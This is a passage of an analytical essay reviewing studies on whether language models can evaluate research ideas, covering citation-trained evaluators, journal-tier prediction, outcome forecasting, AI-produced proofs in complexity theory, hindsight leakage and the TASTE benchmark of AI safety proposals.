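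The models' training labels are ordinary citation counts up to about December 2025. This cut-off is more likely to undervalue slow-to-be-recognised papers if they are recent. A physics paper from 2000 has had 25 years to gain recognition, while a machine learning paper from late 2024 has had about one. Physics supplied 83% of the training pairs, so many of the papers in the training data may have had a reasonably long time to collect citations.

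Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024, matching papers from the same subfield and about the same time. The more cited paper in each pair had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total, which excluded pairs with similar citation counts.

In training, the model reads a pair, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times for each pair, and every answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then compares each answer with the other seven:

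- advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If six of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This method can fail to teach the model about surprising papers. If all eight answers for a pair are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that pair. Suppose a paper looked unpromising but became important twenty years later. Its label may be correct, but a model that picks the other paper every time gets no correction. The training therefore works best on pairs that the model already gets right some of the time.

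The best model started from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. An answer counted as correct only if the model got it right with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 904 pairs of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 194 of those pairs, from September to December 2025 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
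| 611 pairs with very different ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| 160 pairs of biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first set of pairs without special training, so part of this skill doesn't require it. Memory alone can't explain the trained model's ability, because the papers from September to December 2025 appeared after Alibaba had released Qwen3-30B, and its original training data couldn't have shown their later impact. The model also wasn't only recognising famous authors or institutions, since training improved accuracy by a similar amount on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist.

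These results are good evidence that a model can predict which papers will soon be popular. They are much less informative about late recognition, because Tong and colleagues counted the 2025 papers' citations in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to lag behind in citations for their first three years, so an evaluator that gave them all low scores could do very well on this test.

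Training the model on citations instead of reviews didn't make its judgments very different from those of expert reviewers. Tong and colleagues paired ICLR papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's review scores, and the model's choices matched the reviewers' 88.5% of the time. These were easy cases, with a typical gap of six points on a ten-point scale.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only later, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. They haven't tested their model separately on such papers.

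But they have used a smaller version of it to train another model to propose ideas. When three other language models judged which idea would get more citations, they picked the trained model's idea over the untrained version's about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas. If labs train idea generators this way, any bias in the evaluator will affect which ideas get proposed as well as which get selected. An unfashionable idea might then never reach a human who could disagree with the evaluator.

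### When the papers are more alike

An earlier experiment, *TastyBench* (2025), reached a much more negative conclusion. Parv Mahajan and two co-authors built it to measure research taste, which they took to include the ability to choose good projects. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. They also had models compare short summaries of the papers in pairs.

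Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given whole introductions and method sections, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one, but those sections often contain hints about how well a method worked.

The contrast with Tong and colleagues' results probably comes more from the test than from the models. All 38 papers in *TastyBench* were on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so there were no obvious failures to spot. Tong and colleagues drew on whole subfields and discarded close pairs. The *TastyBench* sample is tiny and the models are now old, so it can't show that current models lack taste. But a funder choosing among good proposals on the same topic faces a problem more like the one in *TastyBench*, and an accuracy of 83% on easier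 pairs might not carry over.

### Training on publication decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a target. Citations take years to arrive, depend partly on the journal's prestige and its authors' connections, and aren't available to reviewers when they make their decisions. Gong and colleagues instead trained models on those decisions, using the journal that had published each paper.

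The study covered eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A fixed procedure turned each article into a short pitch containing the research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. The model then learned to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

The test in management research compared the models with people. It used 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025, with 30 in each of four tiers. The models had trained on 4,479 pitches.

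| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average individual editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading models without this training | 31.1% |
| Guessing | 25% |

(The majority votes leave out ties, which for the editors and board members were 31 of the 120 pitches.)

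The untrained models were better at judging pitches than the table suggests. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two pitches 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after it. It could already rank pitches fairly well, so much of what the models learned must have been where one tier ends and the next begins. Without having learned those boundaries, Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Similarly, the human experts agreed moderately well about which pitches were better but hardly at all about tiers.

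The trained models may also have learned cues unrelated to quality. Their accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, and the psychology figure is high for a judgement made without seeing any methods or results. One possible explanation is that some highly ranked journals mostly publish on certain topics, which a model can learn to recognise. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would also have picked up such surface cues, but a model might need the training examples to learn which topics go with which tier.

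Publication tier is probably the worst of these targets for recognising ideas that the consensus wrongly dismisses. Citations can eventually show that a top journal was wrong to reject a paper. But if the target is the journal's tier, the rejection counts as correct by definition, and the model learns that similar ideas belong in minor journals. Ideas that no journal published don't appear in the training data. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

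They recommend using the models for triage, acting on confident predictions directly and having people examine the rest. Among the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident, 94.6% were right. Triage would save a lot of work, but the models' confidence is about what the field would decide. A proposal that breaks an obvious convention of its field could easily get a confident low rating and be rejected without human review.

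One result suggests that such a model could be useful alongside people. On the pitches where the editors and board members reached a clear majority, they, a pair of trained models, or both chose the right tier 77.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the rate expected if the two groups' mistakes were unrelated, so the models weren't just copying the experts' individual errors. A funder could look closely at proposals where the two disagree. The experiment can't show whether those disagreements would contain valuable ideas, because it scores both groups against the journals.

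### Rejected papers that became highly cited

Of these studies, *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of false negatives. The researchers used 20,861 AI papers to train a reviewing model to predict citation-based impact instead of imitating reviewers. They then looked at papers that were published after a conference had rejected them.

Among these papers, the model's scores correlated with later citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human review scores. At the same threshold, the model flagged 10.2% of the high-impact papers and the human reviewers flagged 1.8%. Rasool and colleagues describe this as a 5.6-fold improvement.

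The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers. The sample contains only papers that their low scores had helped to reject, so the human figure was bound to be small. The model also missed about nine in ten of the high-impact papers, even though it had trained on citations.

The usefulness of the 10.2% figure depends on how many ordinary rejected papers the model also flags. If it flags 10% of those too, it does no better than picking at random. The high correlation with citations suggests that the true figure is lower. If it were 1%, then in an archive like the earlier one, with 100 valuable papers among 9,000, the model would flag about 10 of the valuable papers and 89 others. Someone who read all 99 would find about ten valuable papers that the conference had missed, compared with about one if they picked 99 at random.

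The model's true performance could be worse than the reported figures because of leakage, since a language model is likely to have read about a paper that became famous after rejection. Like other citation-trained evaluators, the model also learned from citation counts, so it should be better at finding rejected papers that became popular quickly than ones that took a decade.

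## Judging ideas by results instead of opinion

Citation counts can conflict with reviewers' judgments, but they only show that other researchers paid attention to a paper. Some ideas can be tested more decisively, by running the experiment or proving the theorem. Researchers have begun to check whether people and models can predict such results.

### Predicting which idea will work

An early test was BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced in 2024. It paired the abstract of a published neuroscience paper with a copy that had the same background and method but different results, and the judge had to pick the real one. Language models did better than human experts. However, Wen, Si and colleagues consider this task easy, since even a small model with some extra training gets more than 80% right (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). The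 task also differs from choosing between proposals, which have no results to read.

Wen and colleagues therefore gave their judges descriptions of two AI methods without the results. Both methods had the same goal, such as tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and the judges predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from conference papers that had tested both methods. A method won if it did better on more of the benchmarks, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs tested on fewer than three benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 2024, the cutoff for the training data of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

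GPT-4.1 picked the winning method in a pair 51.9% of the time before training on past pairs and 77.0% afterwards. Wen and colleagues say that models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. This is a little harsh, because an answer counted only if the model chose the same method when the pair's order was reversed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, although a model that consistently followed some irrelevant feature would score about 50%.

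The system could also look up earlier papers. When the untrained model had only their abstracts, it tended to favour the older method in a pair. Summaries of the whole papers reduced this bias and raised accuracy on 600 test pairs from 38.8% to 53.0%. A model's preference for established ideas may therefore come partly from too little information, which is easier to fix than a bias learned from reviewers.

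To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair.

| Judge | Winners picked (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 (64.4%) |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |

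The system's lead is encouraging, but 45 pairs is a small sample and a gap of seven could be partly luck. The experts also had hardly any consensus for the system to overturn. Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but the majority includes that expert's own vote, so five people voting by coin toss would each agree with the majority 69% of the time.

The totals show little about how the system did on the 23 pairs the majority got wrong, which matter most for dismissed ideas. The system must have been right on at least 7 of them to reach 29 correct, but it could have been right on all 23. So *b*, the rate at which an evaluator sides with experts when they are wrong, could be anything from 0 to 0.7.

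### Is the system using shortcuts?

A model could score well on such a test without understanding why methods work. For example, always picking the newer method might be a good strategy, because a new method usually wins in the paper that introduces it. Wen and colleagues checked for this by measuring the system's accuracy separately on pairs the newer method won and pairs the older one won, and it was similar on both. The system also did well after they added the names of famous labs to the descriptions of losing methods.

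They then had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 68.5% of pairs where following the shortcut would give the wrong answer, compared with 81.3% of pairs where it would give the right one. The system leaned somewhat towards complex and specialised methods. It also leaned towards new conceptual frameworks, and was right 81.6% of the time when the method with the newer framework won and 61.2% when that method lost. This is the opposite of the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found in human reviewers, though here every method had already appeared in a paper.

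Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering removed the benefit, and accuracy fell to about 48%. The accurate version gives a verdict without reasons, which is a serious drawback for rescuing dismissed ideas because the experts who rejected an idea would have nothing new to consider except that verdict.

The hardest test used 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Experts or an AI system had proposed the ideas, and researchers had carried them out. The system predicted 21 of the results correctly (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve, and a simple rule such as "the new idea never beats the existing method" might also do well if most new ideas failed.

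Later work suggests that this kind of training doesn't need a very large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from a public index of benchmark results and reports that small trained models matched or beat leading models. But it covers only language research, and its experiments don't show how much such a model would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

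### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Predicting an idea's results is attractive because carrying the idea out is so expensive. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for a new way of prompting language models. They assigned ideas at random within the topics each researcher preferred. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. A project took about 103 hours on average, which at the study's rates of pay comes to roughly $2,700 before computing costs.

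Reviewers had already scored the written ideas. A second group from a similar pool then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed the ideas.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
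| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant. The AI ideas ended up below the human ones on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that final gap isn't statistically significant.

Changes to the plans explain only a little of this. Six AI ideas had called for human ratings of the results, which were too expensive, so the researchers used automatic ratings instead. The gap remained when Si and colleagues left those six out. Their main explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. The second group could see that many methods barely improved on simpler ones, and noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the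 first group had rarely mentioned.

These mistakes were mostly false positives. In Gross and Bergstrom's theory, by contrast, experts doubt a surprising idea until they see results. Both can happen, because reviewers may give the benefit of the doubt to a plausible new prompt but not to a proposal that contradicts what they know.

Experts may have misjudged individual human ideas even though the average score stayed steady, because rises and falls can cancel out. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement scores beforehand even had a moderately negative correlation with those afterwards. Some of the weakness must come from using different reviewers, who would disagree anyway. Still, anyone who had funded only the ideas that scored highest beforehand would probably have passed over several of the better projects.

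The scores reviewers gave after the experiments are still opinions, though better informed. A reviewer could give a low score to an unfashionable method that worked. The benchmark results that Wen and colleagues used are a better target for finding dismissed ideas, as long as benchmark success is what people want from the idea.

### When a proof contradicts the experts

An experiment can fail through poor execution, so the idea's supporters can often keep defending it. A proof is much harder to dispute, particularly if a computer has checked every step. In late 2026, AI systems proved that two widespread expectations in theoretical computer science were wrong.

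The first concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. Trying every possibility takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant *c* > 0, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. This is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

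OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 26 October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the new method takes about 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, ignoring constants. For large enough *n*, that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH ruled out. OpenAI also had a version of the proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which also has a Lean version.

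Bill Gasarch, the blog's other author, happened to have recorded the earlier consensus two years before, in a note he didn't post at the time. It called ETH and two similar conjectures "widely believed". The two similar conjectures concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that AI results overturned all three within about a month. Another of his favourite conjectures, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, turned out to be true.

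The main reason Gasarch's note gives for the belief is that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which he said was "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. Every expert knew about the same failures, so asking more experts would have added almost no evidence. The literature also contained many theorems that assume ETH, and an evaluator trained on it could easily have mistaken their number for evidence that ETH was true.

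The second expectation was about how fast two large matrices, or tables of numbers, can be multiplied. If each has *n* rows and *n* columns, the obvious method takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

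OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4. Its October paper gave a method that reaches this exponent, and human mathematicians soon found other proofs that it can be reached. Its November paper showed that no method can do better. Lean has checked the value of the exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" over the decades that the exponent was 2. Aaronson was always sceptical but had no strong argument that it was higher. A reviewer in 2025 would have had little reason to trust that scepticism over the majority's confidence.

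A proof can change opinion faster than any set of review scores could. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was false, although he hadn't checked the proof himself.

### Proving an idea is different from picking it

These results don't show whether AI can recognise dismissed ideas. The systems worked on mathematical problems and produced proofs. They didn't pick an idea such as "look for a faster way to solve 3-SAT" out of a set of rejected proposals. In OpenAI's large October release, which included the faster matrix method, the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it had been given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

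Recognising a valuable idea in advance matters less, however, if trying it is cheap enough. Someone who can afford to try every problem on a list doesn't need to predict which will succeed, and an unpopular approach gets the same chance as the others. This works in mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, each idea cost $2,700 and took 103 hours to carry out, so someone still had to choose which ideas to try.

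A proof can also show that a result is true without showing that it is important. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November matrix paper contained a result that nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed. It showed that for circuits, the work needed to check whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Researchers had been looking for such a result since the 1970s. Two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found it while reading the paper, which hadn't drawn attention to it. It is evidently possible to produce a valuable idea without recognising its value, even in a field where the proof is available to everyone.

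Practical value is also separate from theoretical importance. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's method that reaches the announced speed tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A theorist would call the result a breakthrough even though an engineer could reasonably ignore it. An evaluator's score for such an idea depends on whether a theorist or an engineer set the target.

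### Hiding the outcome

The most direct way to test an evaluator would be to have it score a dismissed idea as it stood at the time, without any information about what happened next. Hindsight leakage again makes this difficult.

Removing names doesn't prevent leakage in famous cases. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. A current model's training data includes the later finding that continents do move, so the model would rate the proposal highly whoever had written it.

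Disguising the idea can fail for less famous work too, since GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote most of the papers in the earlier experiment on prestige. Even if a model can't recognise the paper, its training data may include later research that used the same technique successfully. A tester could disguise the idea further, perhaps by moving it to an invented field, but that would also remove the facts needed to judge it. Telling the model to pretend that it is 1912 doesn't remove the later information, and the tester can't easily tell whether the answer depended on that information.

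Leakage can also occur before a paper has many citations. Shen found that models' memory of papers predicted citations better for papers from 2024 (a correlation of 0.19) than for those from 2023 (0.06), although the 2024 papers had hardly any citations when the models were trained. The difference may be due to chance, since only 134 of the papers were from 2024, but it suggests that early discussion of a paper can reveal something about its prospects even without citation counts. Using a small model doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, since one of the strongest correlations came from a model with only 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

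### Models with a cut-off date

A cleaner solution is to use a model whose training data ends before the outcome was known. Wen and colleagues did this for recent methods by testing on pairs that included work from after GPT-4.1's cut-off date. They also let the system look up only papers from before that date, because otherwise it could have found the answer.

They also trained GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, on the same 6,000 pairs. Its accuracy rose from 45.0% to only 53.7%, compared with 77.0% for GPT-4.1. They suspect that GPT-3.5 was both a weaker reasoner and out of date, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Any historical test has the same problem, since a model with old data may fail to recognise a good idea just because it is a poor model.

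For older ideas, someone would have to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would try to derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

That would test discovery. An equivalent test for an evaluator would be easier, since the model could read descriptions of Einstein's theory and rival theories of gravity from the same years and predict which would survive. But one success would be weak evidence of how often the model is right, particularly because the testers would have chosen the case knowing how it ended.

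Training such a model also has practical problems. There is far less text from before 1911 than from today, so the model would probably be weaker. Later information can get into the training data through modern introductions to old books or scans with the wrong date. Developers usually train models further on examples of helpful answers, which could also introduce modern knowledge if people wrote them recently. Before testing the model on dismissed ideas, researchers would need to check that it can judge ordinary work from its own period and doesn't know about later events.

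Researchers could use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to test existing models without any new training, because models whose data ended before October 2026 can't have read about it. They could ask these models to rank a proposal to look for a faster 3-SAT method against other proposals that experts doubted just as strongly. A high rank would mean little if the model also gave high ranks to unpopular proposals that failed, so the value of the test would depend as much on which proposals were compared as on the model.

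### A fair historical trial

A proper trial needs many dismissed ideas that later succeeded, each matched with a dismissed idea that didn't. It could work like this:

1. Collect submissions or proposals with a dated rejection and the original scores. Keep those that nearly all reviewers disliked apart from those that divided them, since a second panel might have rescued the latter.
2. Decide what counts as success before looking at any model's scores. An independent experiment that worked is better than a citation count.
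3. Match each success with a failure from the same year and field, with similar review scores, length and type of claim. The failure must be an idea that someone tried properly, because an idea that nobody tried might also have been valuable.
4. Use the text that the original reviewers read, and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes remove names and other clues from both.
5. Use models, and any search tools, with no information from after the rejection. Ask each model afterwards whether it recognises the work or knows what became of it, and drop the whole pair if it does.
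6. Have the model choose between the two ideas in both orders, and compare its accuracy with that of a fresh human panel and simple rules such as picking the longer proposal.

Matching on the original scores is especially useful. If both ideas received the same low scores, an evaluator that only imitated those scores would choose correctly about half the time. A higher success rate would mean that the evaluator had found information that the consensus missed. The same test could include a model trained to predict citations.

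By the usual statistical standards, a trial of this kind needs nearly 200 pairs to distinguish an evaluator that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. That is over four times as many as the experts judged for Wen and colleagues. Public conference archives contain enough rejections, but Huang couldn't find 71% of the rejected ICLR submissions anywhere else, and nobody knows how many of those ideas would have worked. Researchers could carry out a random sample of 200 of them for $540,000, at $2,700 each.

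Running the same pairs through models with different training cut-off dates would be a good check for leakage. Suppose reviewers dismissed an idea in 2024 and an experiment vindicated it in early 2026. If models trained on data up to 2024 already rank it above its match, they are probably detecting some merit in it. If only models trained on data from after the experiment do so, their ranking probably depends on having the result in their training data. Newer models are also more capable, so an improvement alone wouldn't prove leakage, but a sudden jump after the results appeared would suggest it.

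Half of the ideas in the trial are valuable, so an evaluator's success rate there would be far too optimistic for a real archive. An evaluator that flags 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures would be right about 86% of the ideas it flags in the trial. In the earlier example, where one archived idea in 90 is valuable, it would be right about only 6%. The researchers should therefore report the percentage of successes flagged and the percentage of failures flagged separately, so that a funder can work out what to expect from its own rejected ideas.

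## Tests on AI safety research proposals

A fair historical test of evaluators needs dismissed ideas whose outcomes are known, and alignment research has few of these. TASTE ("The AI Safety Taste Evaluation") is the most direct test of whether models can judge alignment proposals, and it scores the models against the opinions of experienced researchers.

### Building TASTE

Baig and colleagues started with 93 research proposals that staff at Anthropic, UK AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had pitched to a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question could have prompted each proposal, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 questions. One was how researchers could anticipate attacks that an AI system's safety tests did not include. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Filtering, mostly by AI, cut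 these to three per question, or 135 in all.

The filtering favoured proposals that resembled the 93 human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel. The filtering therefore probably removed many of the oddest ideas before any researcher saw them, which makes it harder to learn how people and models treat unusual work.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read the three proposals for each question and scored them alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

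Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other. This was sensible because discussion in the mock NIH panels increased agreement within panels but not between them. The table shows how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as someone from the other pair. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
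|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all of the original judgements with only the confident revised ones. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped researchers work out which of their judgements deserved confidence. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the conversation itself probably mattered, though the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons.

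Baig and colleagues also had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An automated evaluator that reads carefully and knows the literature could help with both. But more careful reading won't settle the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% in which they disagreed about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

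For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. A few proposals appeared in a large share of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

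Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. In many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate is often based on comparing one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. The estimate also depends on which pairs are dropped, and ranged from 70% to 82% when these were chosen at random.

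### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, so the scores don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models. Each model read the same scoring guide as the researchers and saw every pair of proposals in both orders, with and without the question that prompted them.

| Judge | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Researchers (estimated) | 77% |
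| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The 19 models averaged 52%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 50%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. The evidence is somewhat stronger because Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, while other models didn't improve consistently. The differences between lower-ranked models mean very little.

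Some of the errors look fixable. The scoring guide instructed models not to worry about how well a proposal answered its question, but they often factored this in anyway when both proposals came from the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on pairs from different questions and only 31% on pairs from the same one. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on same-question pairs to 47%. There were only 18 such pairs, but hiding the question improved five leading models' accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points.

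The comparison also favours the human researchers, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to the scores from before discussion, researchers agreed on 59% of pairs from different questions and 46% of pairs from the same question. These weren't exactly the pairs in the final benchmark, but the results suggest that a researcher working alone might do no better than Fable 5.

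The researchers spent only about six minutes on each proposal alone and four discussing it, and most models wrote no more than a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. That may be enough to spot a muddled plan, but it is very little for deciding whether an unfamiliar research direction will work, which often requires people to check earlier papers. Longer evaluations might change the ranking of the models or the researchers' preferences.

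A small trial from December 2025 also suggests that expert taste is unreliable. The team behind TASTE generated 40 proposals with a different AI system and entered the two they thought were best in a real selection round for the fellowship programme. The selectors, who didn't know that a model had written these two, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are weak evidence, but the experts who picked them and the experts who ranked them clearly disagreed about at least one.

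### Disagreeing with the answer key

TASTE's filters are a reasonable way to get a reliable answer key, but they make TASTE unsuitable for finding false negatives. The filters keep cases where a researcher is confident and sees a large difference, and other researchers tend to agree in those cases. If the researchers share a mistake, a model that avoids the mistake loses a point.

The other pair of researchers had a majority preference for 79 of the 92 pairs of proposals. This preference matched the answer key in 63 cases and contradicted it in 16. Fable 5 agreed with the key on 64% of the 63, so it disagreed with a fairly broad consensus about 23 times. Most of these disagreements may well have been mistakes, but if the model was right in five of them, TASTE still counts all five as errors. Checking which side was right would be expensive, since each proposal describes a project that could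 occupy two people for four months and use up to $15,000 of computing a month.

Even the 16 contested pairs don't help answer this question, because the answer key still uses one researcher's opinion. A model that agreed with the other two researchers would be marked wrong. A single researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, and three researchers together supplied 79. TASTE therefore depends heavily on a few people's views about which safety research is worth doing.

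The main test also asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Both changes could be noise, because Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty for each model at about 10 points either way.

Some models improved when they could read examples of researchers' past scores and comments, and Kimi K3 reached 66%. Their written explanations suggest that they often improved by learning individual researchers' habits. For example, one model wrote that a researcher rarely gave a 4 and seemed to save it for certain kinds of security measurement. A funder might find it useful to predict how a colleague will vote, but a model that learns the colleague's habits will also learn to reject whatever that colleague unfairly rejects.

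### Novelty that models noticed but didn't reward

Baig and colleagues also asked five models, in separate questions, which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. They compared the answers with the models' overall choices and the researchers' preferences.

| Correlation of a model's novelty rating with | Its own choices | Researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
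| Claude Opus 5 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, but the models' own choices hardly depended on novelty. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a model that picked whichever proposal it rated as more novel would have agreed with the researchers on roughly 65% to 72% of pairs, which is higher than every score in the main test.

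The models tended to choose the proposal they considered more important. Their importance ratings correlated with their own choices at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the researchers' preferences at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models and the researchers treated tractability similarly, both tending to choose the proposal that the models thought would be harder to complete.

This resembles Zyskind's finding that models can have information about novelty that their grades don't reflect. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to ask for a separate novelty rating and give it some weight in the final score. This would need testing on new proposals, because with so few pairs each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and the best predictor among several attributes will do well partly by luck.

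The researchers seemed to like novelty, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found among medical reviewers. But a "novel" proposal in TASTE might just be one that adds something to a familiar line of work. Under the scoring guide, researchers were to mark down a proposal that only repeated a well-known paper, and the earlier filtering had probably removed many of the strangest ideas.

The models may also have been right about importance, and the researchers may have underrated it. The labels can't show whether this is so. A developer who trained a model to match them would be choosing the researchers' priorities over the model's without knowing which would lead to better research.

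### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

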